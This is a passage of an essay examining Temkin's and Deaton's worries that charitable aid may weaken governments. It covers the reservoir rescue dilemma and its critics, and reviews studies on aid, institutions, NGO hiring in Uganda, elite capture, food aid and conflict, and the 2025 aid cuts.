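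He then imagines a woman called Uhuru, who sees a child drowning in a reservoir. If she stops to take off her watch, the child will live but suffer severe brain damage. If she dives in at once, the child will be fine, but the watch's battery will leak a little poison into water that a million people drink. In *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism* (2019), Matthew Clark and Theron Pummer count the brain damage as a burden of 10,000 for the child and the pollution as a burden of 1 for each of the 1,000,000 drinkers. The pollution is a hundred times worse in total, but each drinker hardly suffers. Temkin's principle therefore implies that Uhuru produces the better outcome by diving in.

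Now suppose 30,000 rescuers are at the reservoir, each with a different child to save, and all of them reason as Uhuru does.

| What the rescuers do | Burden on the children | Burden on the drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| All take off their watches | 10,000 for each of 30,000 | None |
| All dive in at once | None | 30,000 for each of 1,000,000 |

If the rescuers all dive in, together they produce a much worse outcome, even though each of them chose the better one. Each drinker bears three times the burden that brain damage would have put on a child, and there are over thirty times as many drinkers as children.

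Temkin thinks donors may be in the same position. A single gift might save a life while weakening a government's responsiveness too slightly for any citizen to notice, but a vast number of gifts might weaken it a great deal. He finds it ironic that Singer thought people may have to give more because so few others give, whereas Deaton implies that they may have to give less because so many others do.

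### Objections to the dilemma

MacAskill replies that the reservoir case works only because each dive does more harm (1,000,000) than good (10,000) in total. If a gift to a good charity does more good than harm in total, then a million such gifts should too. He thinks GiveWell's evidence gives good reason to believe that gifts to its recommended charities meet this condition. But Temkin is worried about harms that are tiny for each person and spread across a whole country, which GiveWell's methods are least likely to detect. MacAskill has shown that Temkin needs to establish that these gifts do more harm than good in total, but he has not ruled this out.

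Clark and Pummer attack the principle itself. They first appeal to Anonymity, the idea that it makes no difference to the value of an outcome which person has which level of well-being. They compare two outcomes for the same ten people:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Outcome B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 2 |

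If it does not matter who is at which level, B is clearly better. Its levels run from 2 to 11, while A's run from 1 to 10, so the worst-off person is better off in B, and so is the person at every rank above. But person 10 would lose 8 if B were chosen, while the other nine people would lose only 2 each if A were chosen. The Disperse Additional Burdens View implies that A is better, because its losses are small and spread among more people. Nine is not a vast number of people, but the pattern also holds with 1,001 people, where one person would lose 999 under B and the other thousand would lose 2 each under A.

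Clark and Pummer also appeal to what Temkin calls the Internal Aspects View, which holds that how good an outcome is depends only on its own features, so every outcome has a fixed score. If the rescuers dive in one after another, Temkin's principle implies that each of the 30,000 dives makes the outcome better, so the score should rise each time. Yet the final outcome is worse than the first, which is impossible if the scores are fixed. Temkin accepts this consequence. He has long argued that how good some outcomes are depends on which alternatives they are compared with.

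Effective altruists cannot easily agree with Temkin on this, because they compare charities by amounts of good, such as lives saved, and assume that these amounts do not depend on which alternatives are available. Clark and Pummer add that people may agree with Uhuru for other reasons, perhaps because they ignore small effects on large numbers of people or feel that someone face to face with a drowning child must dive in whatever the outcome. Temkin believes in a special obligation of that sort, so he could approve of Uhuru's dive without relying on his principle about burdens.

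These objections make Temkin's version of the dilemma hard to accept, because it requires an unusual theory of what makes one outcome better than another. But he did not use it to condemn effective altruists. In July 2018 he told Clark and Pummer that pursuing their project was likely to be "both permissible and laudable", though not the most laudable thing a person could do.

### A dilemma without Temkin's principle

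Clark and Pummer accept that coordination failures can cause another kind of each-we dilemma. In their example, the result is 0 if neither of two people acts, −10 if only one acts and 10 if both do. If neither is acting, each would make things worse by starting alone, although they would do better by starting together.

Aid could in principle go wrong in a similar way. In an invented example, which comes from neither Temkin nor his critics, each of 1,000 donors does 1 unit of good by giving, but if more than 100 of them give, their gifts together cause a single harm of 1,500 units.

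| Number who give | Good | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 101 | 101 | 1,500 | −1,399 |
| 999 | 999 | 1,500 | −501 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | −500 |

If everyone gives, the total is −500. If one donor then stops, the total falls to −501, because the harm still happens and that donor's unit of good is lost. So each donor is right to think that giving does more good than stopping, even though all of them together do more harm than good. The example uses ordinary addition, treats everybody alike and gives every outcome a fixed score, so the objections to Temkin's principle do not apply. Donors can solve the problem by coordinating. If exactly 100 of them give, the total is 100, and no single donor can improve it by starting or stopping.

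MacAskill's argument about a million gifts assumes that the harm of one gift does not depend on how many other people give. He concedes that harms might multiply as gifts increase, but he knows of no evidence that they do, and Temkin offers none. Whether aid has thresholds is a factual question. For instance, a health ministry might keep paying for malaria control while foreign help looked temporary, then cut it from the budget once the help looked permanent. Or its spending might fall a little with each gift, in which case an evaluator could subtract each gift's share of the harm. GiveWell is better placed than any single donor to notice a threshold because it directs hundreds of millions of dollars. But a grant as large as the one for Congo is also more likely to cross one.

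## What studies show about aid, government and local services

Trials of bed nets would miss any harm that aid does to governments, so economists have looked for it by comparing countries. They have also studied what happens to public workers and politicians when an outside programme reaches some villages but not others.

### Why comparing countries is so hard

Deaton noted in *Angus Deaton makes the case against aid (and you get to vote)* (2014) that countries that receive more aid relative to the size of their economies tend to grow more slowly, even after economists adjust for the usual influences on growth. Aid may be slowing their growth, but donors may also be sending more money to countries in trouble.

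Growth tends to pick up a few years after aid increases, which defenders of aid can cite in its favor. Deaton replies that the same pattern would appear if donors were responding to trouble. Suppose a country normally grows by 4% a year. A drought cuts growth to 1%, and donors raise aid from 5% to 8% of national income. When the rains return, growth goes back to 4%. Aid looks harmful during the drought, when it is high and growth is low, but looks helpful later because growth rose after aid did. The drought explains both patterns, and the aid may have had no effect on growth.

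Deaton puts more weight on the fact that small countries get more aid relative to their economies than large ones do, yet grow more slowly. He sees no powerful explanation for the slower growth other than aid. This pattern is weak evidence against aid, because small countries also have small home markets and often depend on a few exports, which could slow their growth too.

*Making Progress on Foreign Aid* (Qian, 2014) reviews evidence that donors often give for their own purposes rather than according to need, and shows that very poor countries receive very little of the world's aid. An average across all recipients may therefore be a poor guide to the places that worry Temkin most.

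### Taxes and political institutions

Deaton's argument depends on aid reducing governments' need for taxes. In 2003, Gupta and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund found that governments receiving more grants tended to collect less revenue. Using better revenue data, Morrissey, Prichard and Torrance found no robust evidence of this pattern in *Aid and Taxation* (2014). Economists have no firm evidence that aid generally lowers taxes, though it may do so in particular countries.

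Other researchers leave out taxes and look directly at political institutions. In *Does foreign aid harm political institutions?*, Jones and Tarp (2015) studied 104 countries from 1983 to 2010. They combined ratings of democracy, checks on political decisions, limits on the executive, judicial independence and freedom from political terror into one score, then looked at whether a country's score improved after donors promised it more official aid.

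More aid goes with slightly higher ratings. In one of the models, extra aid worth 1% of GDP goes with a rating 1.71% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings are spread) higher in the next four-year period. About 78% of any improvement carries over into the following period, so if the extra aid continues, the gains build up to 1.71 ÷ (1 − 0.78), or about 7.8% of a standard deviation, which is still small.

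The kind of aid mattered more than the amount. Steady governance aid, for purposes such as public administration and human rights, had a much stronger positive link with the ratings, although governance aid made up only about a tenth of the total. Aid for farming, industry and infrastructure often had a negative link, which was statistically significant in some models. Jones and Tarp suggest that political leaders may find this money easier to misuse.

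Jones and Tarp conclude that the data do not support the claim that aid systematically harms institutions, but they do not say that aid improved them. Donors may have given more aid to governments that were already reforming. Jones and Tarp tried to account for this by using instruments, which are factors that affect how much aid a country gets but should not affect its institutions in any other way. One was whether the country had been a colony. It is hard to believe that colonial rule affected later institutions only through aid, and their own tests suggest that the instruments were weak. The link between aid and better institutions also became small and statistically insignificant when they compared the change in aid with the change in institutional ratings from the beginning to the end of the period.

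The ratings also don't fully capture what Deaton means by responsiveness. They mostly describe the rules of politics, and a government can hold elections while relying on foreigners for its clinics. Jones and Tarp themselves suggest that aid may improve formal legal structures more than it changes how governments behave. Earlier studies they cite had mixed results. Two found that aid harmed institutions, one found that it reduced corruption, and another found no effect on democracy.

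Martin Ravallion, an economist at Georgetown University, responded to Deaton in *On the role of aid in The great escape* (2014). According to a summary of the paper, he accepts that local elites have captured some aid but denies that aid generally has this effect. He would give fragile states long-term help in building institutions rather than cut them off. Brookings' *Angus Deaton, his Nobel Prize and foreign aid* adds that Deaton's chapter on aid refers to much less recent research than the rest of *The Great Escape*.

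The results on steady governance aid fit Ravallion's advice. However, Jones and Tarp also found signs that aid helps more where institutions are already fairly good. This does little to reassure anyone worried about the worst-governed countries, because an average effect close to zero could hide real damage there.

### Wood's case for exempting NGOs

Wood argues on Devpolicy that private donations are usually too small to weaken governments, even if official aid did. Between 2015 and 2019, official aid came to less than 10% of government revenue in more than half of recipient countries, and NGO aid is much smaller. In Australia, which has good data, donations to NGOs are about a quarter the size of government aid.

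Wood also thinks Deaton's tax mechanism doesn't apply to charities, because they help families and communities rather than treasuries. He considers whether people might become comfortable and stop holding their leaders to account, but points out that Australians are comfortable and still demand a great deal from their leaders.

This is a strong reply to the argument about taxes but a weaker one to the worry that governments leave services to charities. Australians are a poor comparison, since they pay their own government for most of their public services and have good reason to complain when it fails. Temkin is mainly worried about the most aid-dependent countries, so the fact that a majority of countries are not among them does little to answer his concern.

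### A charity hires the village health worker

The closest test of Temkin's worry about skilled workers comes from rural Uganda. Around 2009 the government began recruiting village volunteers to visit families with pregnant women or young children. The volunteers gave health advice and basic medicines and referred people to clinics. The government wanted two volunteers in each village, but in the area the researchers studied, it found and kept one in only about half of the villages.

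In June 2010 a large international NGO began a similar programme in 66 of 127 villages, chosen at random. Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda*, used surveys from December 2012 to compare these villages with the rest. The NGO looked for the same sort of person as the government did, but its workers earned about $19 a month in commission by selling soap, fortified oil and other household goods on their visits.

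Where the government had no volunteer, the NGO made households 31 percentage points more likely to receive care from a health worker. But the local school became 5 points less likely to have opened at all in the previous week. The researchers had no data on teachers, but they suspect that the NGO had hired some of them part-time.

In villages where the government had a volunteer, the NGO hired that person about half the time. Across these villages, households became 13.8 percentage points less likely to receive care from any health worker, a fall of almost a quarter.

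The researchers then separated the villages where the NGO hired the volunteer from those where it hired someone else. The table gives each group's estimated difference from similar villages that the NGO did not enter.

| Government volunteer before? | Whom the NGO hired | Households receiving care | Infant deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | A new worker | +33.4 points | −83.7 |
| Yes | The volunteer | −23.7 points | +63.6 |
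| Yes | A second person | +7.0 points | −39.4 |

Only the first row rests fully on random assignment, because the NGO entered villages at random but did not choose its workers that way. The villages where it took on the volunteer tended to be smaller. Deserranno and colleagues adjusted for such differences but still call the last two rows descriptive. The 7-point rise in care could also be due to chance.

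The NGO paid commission on sales and nothing for health advice, which may help explain why a village could lose so much even though the same person still lived there and did a similar job. Other surveys suggest that the NGO's workers spent three to five hours a week on free health services, compared with about ten for government volunteers. The volunteers who applied to the NGO also seem to have cared more about money than those who did not. An NGO that paid for home visits might have avoided some of the harm.

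The NGO probably still saved lives overall. Of the villages it entered, 30 had no volunteer and 36 had one. If it hired the volunteer in half of those 36, and every village counts equally, the figures in the table imply an average fall of about 31 infant deaths per 1,000 births. This rough calculation leaves out the children who missed school, but it shows how a programme could do good on average while making some villages much worse off. The NGO might have done better by asking whether a village already had a volunteer before hiring one.

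The study is also relevant to the charities that GiveWell recommends. Government volunteers hand out free bed nets during national malaria campaigns. In villages where the NGO hired the volunteer, children were less likely to sleep under a net. One charity's hiring can therefore reduce the good done by nets that another charity bought, even if the second charity hires very few people.

*The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (2025), the published version of the study, emphasizes the supply of skilled workers. The NGO often hired the government's volunteer where such workers were scarce, but where they were more plentiful, it hired someone else and added to the government's services. This supports Temkin's view that losing one skilled worker matters most where few others could do the job.

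Government workers elsewhere can be much more tempted to change jobs. Deserranno and colleagues cite figures from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where a new civil servant earned about $78 a month while the United Nations paid low-skilled staff such as janitors $1,164. Such gaps make it likely that workers will leave government jobs, but they do not show how much public services suffer.

The Uganda study does not test whether governments deliberately step back, because the government kept no central record of where its volunteers worked and so could not move them when the NGO arrived. But Deserranno and colleagues cite research in Ghana and on Chinese aid across Africa that found governments moving resources away from regions that received aid projects. Outcomes in those regions got worse, which suggests that the projects did not make up for what the government took away. Moving the resources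 may still be sensible if they go to a neglected region.

### Who gets the credit for a latrine

If aid makes leaders less responsive, they might neglect places where outsiders are already helping. In *Does Development Aid Undermine Political Accountability?*, Guiteras and Mobarak (2016) looked for this neglect in a Bangladeshi programme that randomly assigned subsidies for better sanitation. The programme covered 346 communities and 16,600 households.

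Local leaders spent more time in the communities that received subsidies. In a reply to Deaton for Innovations for Poverty Action, Mobarak explained that they also asked to make speeches when the organisers handed out the benefits. People who heard the speeches began to think better of these leaders, although the leaders had nothing to do with the programme. When a public lottery made it obvious that luck decided who got a subsidy, the winners gave their leader no more credit than the losers did.

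Mobarak presents the results as evidence against Deaton, and the leaders' behaviour counts against the idea that politicians leave aided areas alone. But citizens cannot hold a leader to account very well if they reward him for aid that someone else provided. Leaders who were also responsible for other villages may have visited those less in order to make the extra visits. Charities can reduce confusion about who deserves credit by making clear who is paying and how they choose the recipients. The experiment cannot show whether a national government would raise less tax or neglect its health ministry after twenty years of foreign help.

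### Offshore accounts and wars

The evidence of theft is more direct. In *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (2020), Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers compared World Bank payments to 22 highly aid-dependent countries with foreign bank deposits held by people and companies from those countries. When a country received a large payment, its deposits rose sharply in places known for banking secrecy, such as Switzerland, but not in other financial centres. The increase equalled about 7.5% of the aid and tended to be larger where aid made up more of the economy.

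Andersen and colleagues found that wars, disasters and financial crises did not explain the result, though such events might have led donors to send money just as rich people were moving theirs abroad. The result also held when they used only the variation in payments that came from earlier commitments. The bank data do not identify account holders, so the researchers infer that the money belonged to elites. The data also exclude money that officials stole and spent at home. The study is good evidence of corruption in official aid, and it fits Temkin's focus on aid-dependent countries, but it provides much less evidence about NGOs.

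Losses can be far worse in a war. Deaton suggests that perhaps two-thirds of the emergency aid at Goma went towards preparing the killers to return to Rwanda. The best-known attempt to find a general pattern is *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict* (2014) by Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian. They used the fact that the United States ships more wheat as aid after good harvests, which are unrelated to wars in Africa or Asia. In the years after large American harvests, countries that regularly received food aid had more civil conflict than countries that seldom did. They concluded that food aid made civil wars more common, mainly by making them last longer.

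Paul Christian and Christopher Barrett disputed Nunn and Qian's evidence that food aid prolongs wars in *Revisiting the Effect of Food Aid on Conflict* (2017). American wheat production rose for years and then fell, and so did conflict in the countries that regularly received food aid. Two trends with the same shape can appear related even if neither affects the other. In Christian and Barrett's simulations, Nunn and Qian's method could make food aid look harmful even when it had no effect on conflict or prevented it. This removes much of the reason to think that food aid generally prolongs wars, though it does not prove that food aid is harmless in war.

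### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The most widely quoted estimate of the effects of the record fall in official aid in 2025 is a projection, not a count of people who have died, so it does not test Deaton's argument as observed results might. Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, projected that cuts to American aid could cause more than 14 million extra deaths by 2030, including over 4.5 million among children under five. They estimated the past link between American aid and death rates in 133 countries, then modelled what would happen if deep cuts continued. Their projection therefore depends partly on comparisons between countries, which have the difficulties that Deaton describes.

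Direct evidence of disruption came sooner, from a World Health Organization survey of 108 of its country offices in March and April 2025. About 70% reported disrupted health services. Deaths are harder to count because many poor countries do not register all of them and rely on household surveys instead. The cuts also disrupted the Demographic and Health Surveys, a US-funded programme that had long provided much of this information.

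Some governments moved to replace the lost money. In February 2025, Nigeria's parliament added about $200 million to the health budget. Deaton's theory predicts this kind of response, but approving money is easier than turning it into working clinics. In a brief on Uganda, the International Growth Centre (2026) describes health workers who draw salaries but are often absent, so patients must pay private providers or go without care. Donors there had also been duplicating one another's work before the cuts.

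A sudden withdrawal of aid is a poor test of Deaton's claim. A patient who loses HIV treatment can die long before a government improves its tax system or is voted out. Extra deaths would not refute Deaton, who accepts that aid can save lives and expects the benefits of ending it to come later. An emergency budget would not prove him right either, since a government may find money for a year without becoming more responsive to its citizens. A government with several years' warning might also respond quite differently from one that lost its funding within weeks.

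Researchers may learn more from the cuts over time. The US government did not make them in response to recipient governments getting better or worse, so studying them avoids part of the problem with older comparisons. Researchers could compare countries that lost a lot of aid with similar countries that lost little, to see whether taxes, public services and elections develop differently over the next ten years. They would still have to account for debts, wars and other donors' decisions.
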